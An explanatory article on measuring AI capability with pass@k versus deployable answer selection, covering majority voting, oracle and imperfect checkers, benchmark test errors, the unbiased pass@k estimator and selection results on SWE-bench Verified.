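# Oracle-checked pass@k and deployable answer selection as measures of AI capability

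## Two ways to count success over many attempts

Pass@k measures how well an AI system solves problems when it may try each one k times. A problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. Researchers first used it for computer programs, which they could run against tests, and later for mathematics and other subjects. But a person who asks an AI system a question usually wants one answer, not ten attempts with a correct one among them. A stricter measure has the system pick a single answer, using only what it has in ordinary use, and counts the problem as solved if that answer is correct.

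The two counts can differ greatly. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used a small language model to generate 10,000 answers to each of 128 maths problems. At least one answer was correct for 98% of the problems, while a common method of picking one answer was right on about 41%.

### Why one model gives different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. A token with score z has a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is about 2.7 times as likely as the other at T = 1, 7.4 times at T = 0.5, and 1.6 times at T = 2. An unusual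 draw early in a solution can change everything after it, so two runs on the same question may well end in different answers.

Higher temperatures give more variety but also more mistakes. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured this tradeoff in four models. For most questions, they drew about 1,500 answers at each of 16 or more temperatures. Nearly all the questions followed one of two patterns. On some, the model is right every time at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token, and gets worse as the temperature rises. On others, it is wrong every time at temperature zero, improves as the temperature rises, and then declines. The model can answer this second group correctly only with some randomness, which is a large part of why people sample repeatedly.

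Some of the variation is unintended. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) distinguishes the deliberate randomness of sampling from the accidental randomness that comes from the servers. In a September 2025 experiment reported in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different texts, even at temperature zero, which removes the sampling randomness. All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This changes how the results are rounded, which can change the text.

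A sample, or attempt, is one complete answer, program, proof or agent run that a system produces for a problem. The pool is all the samples for one problem. A checker, which many papers call a "verifier", is anything that judges a sample right or wrong, such as an answer key, a test suite, a program that checks formal proofs, another model or a person. An oracle is a checker that uses the ground truth, meaning the correct answer as known to the people who set the problem, and that the system could not consult when deployed. In an exam, the examiner's answer key is an oracle, but a calculator on the desk is not, because the student can use it during the exam.

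### Three questions, ten samples each

Suppose a model answers three questions, A, B and C, ten times each. It does well on A. On B, only three samples are correct, but no wrong answer appears more than twice. On C, only one sample is correct, and six others give the same wrong answer.

| Question | Correct samples | Most common wrong answer | Chance that one sample is correct | Most frequent answer | Any sample correct? |
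|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | at most 2 samples | 80% | correct | yes |
| B | 3 of 10 | at most 2 samples | 30% | correct | yes |
| C | 1 of 10 | 6 samples | 10% | wrong | yes |
| Score over all three | | | **40%** | **67%** | **100%** |

The 40% is pass@1, the average chance that a single sample is correct. The 67% comes from majority vote, which picks the most frequent final answer in the pool, even if it has half the votes or fewer. On B, three votes are enough. Majority vote is a selection rule, a procedure that picks one answer from the pool using only what the system has available in deployment. Selected accuracy is the share of problems on which the picked answer is correct. The 100% is coverage, also called pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Here, k = 10.

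All three figures describe the same thirty samples, but their usefulness depends on who will act on the answers. Suppose the questions are about what load a beam can carry, and an engineer will build based on whatever answer comes back.

With one query per beam, the engineer should expect to be right 40% of the time. That figure is an average over very different cases, and the engineer can't tell from a single answer whether the question is like A or like C.

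With ten queries per beam and a majority vote, two of the three beams hold. The engineer can follow this procedure without knowing any answers in advance, so 67% fairly describes the success rate they would get. However, the wrong answer on C wins with six votes while the right answer on B wins with only three, so an engineer who takes wide agreement as a sign of safety will worry about B when C is the beam that fails.

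The 100% means that the right load for every beam is among its ten samples. B's samples contain at least five different loads, and the engineer can't use them without an independent way to calculate the load. If the beams were padlocks and the answers were combinations, each padlock would serve as the checker, available when the engineer needed it. C's ten samples contain at most five different combinations, so the engineer would open that lock within five tries, and 100% would be the right figure.

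Many ordinary users fall somewhere between the beam and padlock examples. Liu, Liu and colleagues note in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (2024) that people often regenerate a response until they get a satisfactory one. These users check the answers themselves, so how much they benefit from the model's coverage depends on whether they can tell a correct answer from one that only seems satisfactory.

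The oracle gap is coverage minus selected accuracy on the same pool, which is 33 percentage points here. Recovery is the share of the gain from pass@1 to coverage that a selection rule achieves. Majority vote achieves 27 of the 60 points, a recovery of 44%.

Voting can work even when most samples are wrong, as on B, because wrong samples tend to be spread across different answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which made the method popular, started from the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree on their final answer more often than faulty ones do. Voting over 40 samples per question raised the score of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% with one answer at temperature zero to 74.4%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a case almost identical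 to B, in which a model is right only 30% of the time but the correct answer still wins the vote if the errors are diverse.

C is the case where the hypothesis fails. If its ten samples are typical of the model, drawing a hundred more will make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote, even though coverage will improve because the pool is more likely to contain a correct sample.

### What the early users of pass@k knew

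Voting also needs answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Two correct programs rarely look alike, so code generation researchers had to handle selection in other ways. Pass@k comes from their field.

Pass@k is usually traced to *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019), which presented a system for translating pseudocode into C++. The pseudocode described each line of a program in plain language. A translation model proposed up to 100 candidates for each line, and the system searched through combinations of them. It had a limited number of trials, in each of which it could compile one program and run it on a few public tests. It then had to submit a single program, which had to pass hidden tests as well. Taking the top candidate for every line succeeded about 25% of the time, and a search with 100 trials raised this to 44.7%.

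The 44.7% is a selected accuracy because the hidden tests played no part in the choice. Kulal and colleagues reported the ceiling separately as the "oracle success rate". For 55.2% of the programs in one test set and 71.4% in the other, every line had a correct candidate somewhere on its list. The search with 100 trials succeeded on 34.2% and 53.7% of the programs in those sets, according to *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback* (2020). Bad choices do not explain the whole difference, because the ceiling assumes unlimited search and 100 trials cover very few of the possible combinations. Later papers credit SPoC with pass@k, which is a bit loose because its main score was selected accuracy, the stricter of the two counts.

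*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), OpenAI's paper on its Codex models, introduced the version of pass@k now in common use and the standard formula for estimating it. The paper also introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with unit tests. Its strongest model, Codex-S, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, at least one sample passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems.

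The same figure in the paper includes a third result, between those two numbers. Chen and colleagues had in mind a programmer using autocomplete who has no unit tests and does not want to read a hundred suggestions, so the system must pick one. They tried picking the sample with the highest mean token log-probability, roughly the program most typical of what the model tends to write, and this solved 44.5% of the problems. They wrote that the higher number leaves the choice to "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests".

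That selection rule recovered 17% of the rise to coverage when measured from 37.7%, and 27% when measured from 32.2%, the paper's figure for single samples from Codex-S at temperature 0.8. The second comparison seems fairer because the pool was sampled at that same high temperature. Either way, most of the rise depends on the oracle.

The same paper has a case where a checker available to the system nearly closes the gap. APPS, another set of programming problems, includes three example tests in each problem statement, so a system may use them. On the introductory problems, a Codex model solved 4.1% with one sample and 25.0% with a thousand samples and an oracle. It solved 22.8% when the system drew a thousand samples, discarded those that failed the three example tests, and submitted one of the rest.

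The abstract is less precise than the body because it reports that "we solve 70.2% of our problems with 100 samples per problem" without mentioning the oracle.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) made the same distinction in mathematics a few months later, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the paper that introduced GSM8K. They used "test@100" for the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 100 guesses. This measure helped them decide when to stop training the model that wrote the solutions, since longer training made its guesses too alike. For their results, they trained a second model to grade solutions and counted only the highest-ranked of 100 solutions to each problem.

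*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) uses notation that distinguishes the two measures. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, drew up to a million programs per problem, but contests penalise wrong submissions. The main score was therefore 10@k, the share of problems solved with ten submissions chosen from k samples, using only information available to a human competitor. In this notation pass@k is k@k, since every sample is submitted, and Li and colleagues call it "an upper bound metric".

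To get from a million programs to ten, AlphaCode first ran them all on the example tests in the problem statement. This removed about 99% of them but could still leave tens of thousands. A separate model then generated new test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest. This adapts majority voting to code and makes the same assumption, that correct programs behave alike while wrong ones fail in different ways. AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the validation problems with a million samples each, and 29.6% of the test problems with 100,000 each. Drawing more samples helped when the system used filtering and grouping, but not when the ten were picked at random. Even with filtering and grouping, the solve rate stayed far below pass@k.

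Allowing ten submissions is more lenient than allowing one answer, but it is realistic here because a contest server tells competitors whether a submission passed. In simulated entries to ten real contests, AlphaCode used an average of 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved.

Li and colleagues also checked the tests. For each of several benchmarks, they took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each. False positives, wrong programs that the checker accepts, made up 30% of those programs on HumanEval and 60% on APPS. So even the oracle figures in the Codex paper are probably too high as counts of correct programs, and the gap nearly closes on APPS partly because two weak sets of tests agree with each other.

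In 2024, Brown and colleagues applied the measure to code, formal proofs and ordinary maths problems, and they were explicit about the assumption. For code and formal proofs, they treated the tests and the proof checker as tools that a system could run for itself. For the maths problems, they wrote that coverage corresponds to an "oracle verifier", because answers were checked against the answer key.

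## Deciding whether the checker would be there in use

Anyone who scores a system on many samples must first decide, as Brown and colleagues did, which checkers the system could run itself. The simplest way is to list all the information that affects which sample is counted as the answer, then ask whether the system would have each item in real use, when nobody yet knows the correct answer.

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) lists what each method needs from tests in competitive programming. The paper uses an oracle only for scoring, and assumes that the checker available in deployment may be weak or missing. A test has two parts, an input for the program and the output it should produce. Resampling until a program passes needs both. Majority vote needs only the inputs because it groups programs by their outputs, as AlphaCode did. The paper's own method needs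 neither, since the model invents related problems, trains on them, and then attempts the real one.

A list this detailed also shows where the evaluation relied on the oracle. In the paper's main comparison, majority vote ran the programs on the inputs of the private tests as well as the public ones. A deployed system would have to make up its own inputs, so the voting score is probably slightly too high. The choice of problems also relied on the oracle, since the paper kept only those that the original model solved at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70% of the time. The method's reported gain of 35 percentage points without a checker therefore applies to problems the model was already known to be able to solve. On problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, the gain was close to zero.

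### From proof checkers to expert readers

| Checker | Available in use? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker such as Lean | Yes, once someone has written the formal statement | The statement may not match the intended problem |
| Tests supplied with the task | Yes | Wrong programs can pass |
| Tests the system writes | Yes | The tests may be wrong |
| Hidden benchmark tests | No | They can pass wrong programs and fail correct ones |
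| Answer key | No | A right answer can come from bad reasoning |
| Expert reader | For a few samples | Time, and overlooked errors |

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A system can run the checker thousands of times while working on an unsolved problem, so pass@k with Lean as the checker is a score that a user could get in practice. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call proof checkers "oracle" verifiers because they accept no wrong proofs. The label is a little confusing because it describes how accurate the checker is but not whether the system can use it.

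The research group Epoch AI uses Lean to check proofs for a set of conjectures. For each one, a model must prove either the conjecture or its negation. The alternative was to pose only problems whose solution is an object that a program can test, such as a graph or a polynomial. Epoch AI says that most open problems don't fit that format, and that the automatic tests for those that do give false positives and false negatives.

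Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but somebody has to write that statement, and a proof can be valid even if the statement doesn't match what they meant. In November 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of number 124 in a well-known list of Paul Erdős's problems. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, reported this on the Lean community's forum, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first had to confirm that the statement was correct. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers, and in two of them he left out a key hypothesis. Aristotle had proved the version without that hypothesis, which is easier and follows from a known result.

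*AI4SLT* (2026), which presents a Lean library for statistical learning theory, calls a successful proof of a wrongly formalised statement the project's most dangerous failure. Three wrong statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review. In each case the agent kept leaving a gap in the proof and proposing more drastic rewrites, until a human constructed a counterexample showing that the statement was wrong. These errors were arguably easier to notice because a false statement resists proof. A statement that is true but easier than the intended one, as with Erdős 124, can be proved without any sign that something is wrong. *AI4SLT* recommends that a human review every statement before the proof attempts begin, so the system would also need a human reviewer in use.

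The same problem affects models that first write a proof in ordinary mathematical language and then translate it into Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that no existing AI translator can guarantee that the two versions mean the same thing, so a valid Lean proof may accompany a wrong informal one. Benchmarks also have such defects. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) categorizes them, and one category covers problems whose original wording is already ambiguous, ill-posed or false. The checking program may also have bugs. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits showed a tiny bogus proof of the theorem that Lean accepted because of a bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1. The developers have since fixed it.

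Tests supplied with a task, like the three examples in each APPS problem, are available to the system. How much they help depends on which cases they leave out. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) ran 80,403 programs for programming-contest problems against both the public tests and the full set, and found that the public tests rarely accepted wrong programs. The ordinary HumanEval tests accept wrong programs more often, at least with strong models.

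Bug reports seldom come with working tests, but a system can write some. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) describes e-Otter++, which writes candidate tests from the report and the unrepaired code. A good test fails on the unrepaired code and passes on the repaired code. The system can confirm the failure, but the repaired code doesn't exist yet, so it generates several candidate repairs and uses them as stand-ins when it picks one of the tests.

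On a benchmark of 449 real issues, the selected test was good 63% of the time. In the other cases, it either missed the bug or rejected the developers' own fix. Self-written tests are therefore available in use, but a system that relies on them will often discard patches it should keep.

Only some of the tests used to score SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real software projects, would be available to a deployed agent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says that the model receives the text of the issue and the repository but is not shown the tests used for scoring. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains that some of those tests were already in the repository before the fix, and that the developers added the others together with their fix. A deployed agent could use the older tests to filter its patches, but not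 the newer ones, because they would not exist until someone had solved the issue.

A user who had the answer key wouldn't need the model. Grading by the key can also give credit for bad work. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that flawed reasoning sometimes arrives at the correct number.

Experts can judge work that no program can, but only a little of it. If a mathematician is willing to read five proofs and can tell which is right, pass@5 roughly describes what they could get from the model, but pass@10,000 does not, because they couldn't read that many. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) presents an automatic substitute, in which one component searches a solution piece by piece for errors and another checks whether each proposed error is real. This kind of checker is available in use, but it makes mistakes.

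### Resampling with an imperfect checker

Suppose a system draws samples until its checker accepts one, and hands that one over. Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, t the chance that the checker accepts a correct sample, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability p·t, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1−p)·f. The system hands over the first accepted sample, so the chance that its answer is correct is

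p·t / (p·t + (1−p)·f).

Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct samples and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, a thousand samples contain 100 correct ones and 900 wrong ones. The checker accepts 95 of the correct samples and 90 of the wrong ones, so an accepted answer is correct about 51% of the time. If the model is right only 1% of the time, the checker accepts 9.5 correct samples per thousand and 99 wrong ones, and an accepted answer is correct about 9% of the time.

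The formula doesn't include the number of samples, which matters only if the system has to stop before the checker accepts one. For that case, Iyengar gives the exact result as the formula multiplied by the chance that the checker accepts at least one sample. The figures for the model that is right 1% of the time are below.

| Samples | Coverage | Chance of handing over a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
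| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | 63% | 9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

Selecting answers with this checker captures almost none of the coverage at a thousand samples, even though the checker is available and is right at least 90% of the time on both correct and incorrect samples.

When the checker accepts a sample, the odds that the sample is correct are multiplied by t/f, which is 9.5 here. That turns odds of 1 to 9 into roughly even odds, but it turns the weaker model's odds of 1 to 99 into only about 1 to 10. To reach 90% accuracy with the weaker model, the checker could accept no more than about one in a thousand wrong samples.

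Rejecting correct samples does much less damage when the system can draw more, as it usually can. In one of Iyengar's tests on SWE-bench Verified, an agent resolved 32.5% of the issues with a single attempt at each. Discarding patches that a model judged doubtful lowered this to 25.1%, because some of the discarded patches were correct and there were no others to replace them.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and p and f can vary a lot between problems. Stroebl and colleagues measured the combined effect across problems in 2024, on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks. They used each benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker and the larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the standard for correctness. For each model, they used at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. They then calculated how often a program that passed the ordinary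 tests also passed the extended ones, which is the accuracy that resampling approaches as the number of allowed attempts grows.

A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. For many of these models, the share that were correct was below the accuracy of a single sample from GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, so no amount of resampling with those tests would have let them match GPT-4o.

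They also tested the effect of penalizing wrong answers. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the ordinary tests lost between zero and eight points, depending on the setting, and finding no passing program scored zero. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though sampling itself carried no penalty. With a penalty of four points, it was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts at all.

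When a checker accepts some wrong programs, later attempts add a larger share of them, because most easy tasks already have an accepted program. In a simplified model with figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues class 58% of tasks as easy, where a sample is correct 87% of the time, and 42% as hard, where it is correct 13% of the time. The checker accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On these figures, the first attempt yields an accepted correct program on 56% of tasks and an accepted wrong one on 11%. The second attempt adds correct programs on another 8% of tasks and wrong ones on another 6%. The third adds 3% correct and 4% wrong, because almost all the remaining tasks are hard. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

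These results come from older models on short exercises, and they varied between models. With Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, false positives grew slowly with the number of attempts, and the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not find an intuitive reason for the difference. The exact figures probably don't apply well to today's models, but the ceiling in the formula applies to any model with a checker that sometimes accepts wrong samples.

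"False positive rate" can mean two things here, and they move in opposite directions as models get stronger. Stroebl and colleagues compare models by the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is lower for stronger models. Iyengar reanalysed their data and computed f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. On HumanEval, f rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are closer to being right. A strong model's accepted programs are still more likely to be correct, because it makes few mistakes. If a model is correct 90% of the time and f is 31%, about 97% of its accepted programs are correct, compared with about 88% for a model that is correct 10% of the time with f at 1.5%. Because f depends on the model, anyone who applies the formula has to measure it again whenever the model changes, even if the tests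 stay the same.

Tests either pass a program or fail it, but many checkers give a score, and the user can set the minimum score to accept. A stricter threshold lowers f and usually lowers t as well. The ROC curve plots t against f across all thresholds, and Dorner and colleagues used it to work out how accuracy grows with the number of samples. A stricter threshold takes more samples to satisfy, so here extra computing can raise accuracy. If some wrong answers still get top scores, accuracy has a limit, given by the same formula with t/f set to the value it approaches at the strictest thresholds. If that value is 50, a model that is right 1% of the time can reach about 34%. Picking the highest-scoring of N samples leads to the same limit, though it generally needs more samples to reach a given accuracy.

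Dorner and colleagues also proved that accuracy with few samples is a poor guide to the limit it approaches as samples increase. Early accuracy depends on how the checker treats the worst answers, while the limit depends on how it treats the answers it scores highest. In their experiment on GSM8K, two Qwen3 models of very different sizes, used as checkers, selected answers equally well from small numbers of samples, but one did clearly better than the other at larger numbers. Extrapolating a selection rule's accuracy from four samples to a thousand could therefore be badly wrong.

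### Errors in the benchmark's own tests

The tests used as ground truth can also be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 28 MBPP+ tasks on which every program that passed the ordinary tests failed the extended ones, regardless of the model. The main cause was a comparison function that crashed on large numbers. They dropped another 29 MBPP+ tasks and 14 HumanEval+ tasks because some programs passed the extended tests but failed the ordinary ones, which suggests the two sets of tests were inconsistent.

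Yu and colleagues looked for wrong patches that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025 and had GPT-5 write additional tests. Some of these covered code that the fix affects but the existing tests had missed. For others, GPT-5 wrote deliberately wrong fixes that passed every existing test, then tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.78%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. Scores fell by a similar amount on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, so harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests.

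The 19.78% may be somewhat high. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' fix, and they corrected those tests. Leaving these tasks out reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15%. Their leading example is also debatable. The issue is a request to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program, and the new test rejects 25 patches that fail when the password is not text. Their summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords.

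Such errors matter more as the number of samples grows, because each wrong sample is another one the tests might accept. Suppose a model can never solve a certain problem, but the tests accept 1% of its wrong programs. The benchmark will count the problem as solved 1% of the time with one sample and 63% of the time with a hundred. Measured coverage can therefore rise partly because the tests accept wrong programs.

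OpenAI found the opposite error on the same benchmark. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each task. Of the audited tasks, 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or description. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 struggled with, but the faulty tasks still make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500.

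The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests required a particular implementation. One task's tests import the function "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so many correct solutions fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. In one case the developers had fixed three issues at once, and the tests covered all three while the description covered only one. Drawing more samples helps little on such tasks, because a correct solution fails unless it happens to match the hidden detail. The original SWE-bench also had tests that could fail because of the operating system or Python version.

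Some models may have already seen the hidden details in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require an "edit_only" parameter that the description doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. It had probably learned this from public text about the finished software, and no such text would exist yet for a new issue.

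## Measuring coverage and selected accuracy on the same samples

Coverage and selected accuracy can be compared fairly only if both are measured on the same samples. If they come from separate runs, some of the difference between them is due to chance, and some may be due to different sampling settings. In the Codex experiments, Chen and colleagues found that one mid-sized model did best at temperature 0.2 with one attempt per problem and at 0.8 with a hundred. If a paper reports each score at its own best temperature, the two scores come from different sets of samples.

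An evaluator can avoid this by generating, choosing and grading in that order:

1. Draw k samples for each problem and save them all.
2. Run each selection rule on the saved samples. The rule may use the problem and any checker that would exist in deployment, but not the answer key or the hidden tests.
3. Record which sample each rule picked, and only then grade the whole pool with the oracle.
4. Report pass@1, coverage and selected accuracy for the same k, with the full cost of generating and choosing.

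The order matters because an evaluator who has seen the grades can adjust a rule, even without meaning to, until it picks the correct samples. Saving the pool also lets the evaluator try another rule later without generating new samples.

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for each of 100 contest problems, then read the three to choose one to submit. They got 376 of 500 submissions right, compared with 419 when they attempted each problem once, even though 457 of the 500 saved pools contained a correct program. Most of the losses came from judging steps that returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases would have raised the total to 437, and picking the program that passed the most public examples would have raised it to 453.

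A missing choice has to count as a failure because the user gets nothing, but it is worth counting separately from a wrong choice because a simple fallback fixes it. Yang and colleagues ran these replays after the main experiment, so the higher totals are more useful for explaining the loss than for predicting future results.

They also counted the dollar cost of every call, including the judging. On 60 maths problems, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote three answers to each, judged them, and got 52 problems right at 17.6 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger and more expensive model, got 57 right with one answer each, at 10.3 cents per problem. At DeepSeek's half-price rate, the DeepSeek run would cost 8.8 cents per problem, so the comparison depends on the price as well as on k.

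### Estimating coverage from a stored pool

Coverage for the whole pool is a simple count, but evaluators often also want coverage for a smaller k, such as four samples from a pool of eight. Using only the first four samples works but wastes half the data.

The formula that Chen and colleagues introduced uses all of it. Suppose a pool has n samples, of which c are correct. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of them, and C(n−c, k) of those choices contain only wrong samples. The share of choices with at least one correct sample is therefore

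1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k).

There are 70 ways to choose four of eight samples. If two of the eight are correct, 15 of those choices contain no correct sample, so the pass@4 estimate is 1 − 15/70 = 0.786.

The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which takes c/n as the chance that a sample is correct, underestimates pass@k. Here it gives 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.684. It is equivalent to drawing four samples from the pool and putting each one back before the next draw. The same wrong sample can then come up twice, which lowers the chance of finding a correct one.

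The shortcut would be right if the evaluator knew the model's true chance of success per sample. If that chance is 25%, the chance of at least one success in four samples is 68.4%. But the evaluator sees only one pool of eight samples, and the number of correct samples varies from pool to pool. The two estimates behave as follows for a model whose true chance is 25%.

| Correct samples out of 8 | How often this happens | Formula | Shortcut |
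|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 26.7% | 0.500 | 0.414 |
| 2 | 31.1% | 0.786 | 0.684 |
| 3 | 20.8% | 0.929 | 0.847 |
| 4 | 8.7% | 0.986 | 0.938 |
| 5 or more | 2.7% | 1.000 | 0.980 or more |
| **Average** | | **0.684** | **0.607** |

The formula's estimate is too high for some pools and too low for others, but it is right on average, because any four samples from the pool are as likely to include a correct answer as four fresh ones, and the formula averages over every such set. The shortcut is too low on average because its curve flattens as c rises, so an unlucky pool lowers the estimate more than an equally lucky one raises it. Chen and colleagues found that this shortfall persists even when n is more than five times k. The shortfall shrinks as n grows, so a model can seem to improve just because someone drew more samples from it.

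The formula is right on average, but its estimate for a single problem can be far off. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends drawing at least two to four times as many samples as the largest k. Very hard problems need more, because the chance of success on them can be extremely small, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, its true coverage at k = 100 is about 10%. With 200 samples, there is an 82% chance that none is correct and the estimate is zero. Otherwise, the estimate is at least 50%.

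The evaluator should apply the formula to each problem and then average, as *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) does. Suppose a model gets all eight samples right on one problem and all eight wrong on another. Its coverage is 50% for any k. Pooling all sixteen samples and applying the formula once, with k = 4, would give 96%.

Selected accuracy has no such formula, because a rule's choice depends on the other samples in the pool. To estimate it for a smaller k, the evaluator has to run the rule on sets of k samples drawn from the saved pool and average the results.

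### Recovery on SWE-bench Verified

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, measured coverage and selected accuracy on the same samples for the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, work on each issue eight times and saved the resulting patches. Model judges then chose among the patches in two stages. First, critics read the issue and one patch at a time and voted on whether the patch fixed the issue without breaking anything. Patches with too few votes were dropped. A comparator then read the remaining patches two at a time, in both orders, and a patch won only if the comparator preferred it both times. The patch with the most wins became the answer. The researchers used the hidden tests only for scoring.

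| What counts as the answer | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One separate run | 335 | 67.0% |
| A random patch from the pool | 342 on average | 68.4% |
| The patch the judges picked | 382 | 76.4% |
| Any correct patch in the pool | 395 | 79.0% |

Written as a formula, recovery is

(selected accuracy − pass@1) / (coverage − pass@1).

To measure how much of the available gain a selection rule captures, subtract the accuracy of picking at random from the rule's accuracy, then divide by the gap between coverage and random accuracy. The result is 1 if the rule finds a correct sample whenever there is one, 0 if it does only as well as picking at random, and negative if it does worse. Sunkaraneni and colleagues report (76.4 − 67.0) / (79.0 − 67.0), or 78.3%.

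However, the 67.0% comes from a separate run, not from the eight patches. With the pool's own average of 68.4% as the baseline, recovery is about 75%. The difference is small here, but the pool's average is the cleaner baseline, because a rule that picked patches at random would seem to recover 12% of the gain if measured from 67.0%.

Yang and colleagues divide selected accuracy by coverage, which gives the share of covered problems on which the system returns a correct answer. This ratio is 97% in this experiment, compared with a recovery of 75%, but picking at random would score 87% because most of the patches are correct on many tasks. Recovery corrects for this, but it is unstable when coverage is close to pass@1. If the gap were only one percentage point, a single task out of 500 would change recovery by 20 points. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*,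 treat a ratio similar to recovery as secondary for this reason. They add that computing a confidence interval for it requires recomputing the numerator and denominator together.

The system failed on 118 tasks. On 105 of them (89%), none of the eight patches was correct. On the other 13 (11%), at least one patch was correct, but the judges picked a wrong one. Better judges, or more information for the judges, could help only with those 13. Solving the other 105 would require a better model, different prompting, or better tools. More patches from the same model would barely help, since doubling the pool to 16 raised coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%.

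Some of the 105 may not be the model's fault, because some of the benchmark's tests reject correct patches, as OpenAI's audit found.

Writing the eight patches cost about 90 cents per task, or 11 cents each. Judging them, with five critic votes per patch and three comparison votes per pair, brought the total to $1.25. This process gained eight points over choosing a patch at random, at about eleven times the cost of writing a single patch. Judging used 2.8% of the tokens but accounted for 28% of the cost, so token counts would greatly understate how much it added to the bill. Most of the patch-writing tokens were input, which providers usually charge less for than output.

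### What repeated judging can add

High coverage means that a correct sample is probably in the pool, but it doesn't help anyone recognise it. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this with a constructed family of tasks. In the simplest case, a question has two possible answers, and the model gives each half the time. Ten samples will include the right answer 99.9% of the time, but they would look the same if the other answer were right. A selection rule that uses only the samples will therefore pick a given answer as often when it is wrong as when it is right, so it can't beat a coin toss in both cases, however many samples it has.

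The proof also covers questions where only one of a hundred possible answers is wrong. Nearly every sample is then correct, but it is still impossible to tell from the samples which answer is wrong.

Real samples usually do contain some information, and majority vote relies on it, but the most frequent answer can still be wrong.

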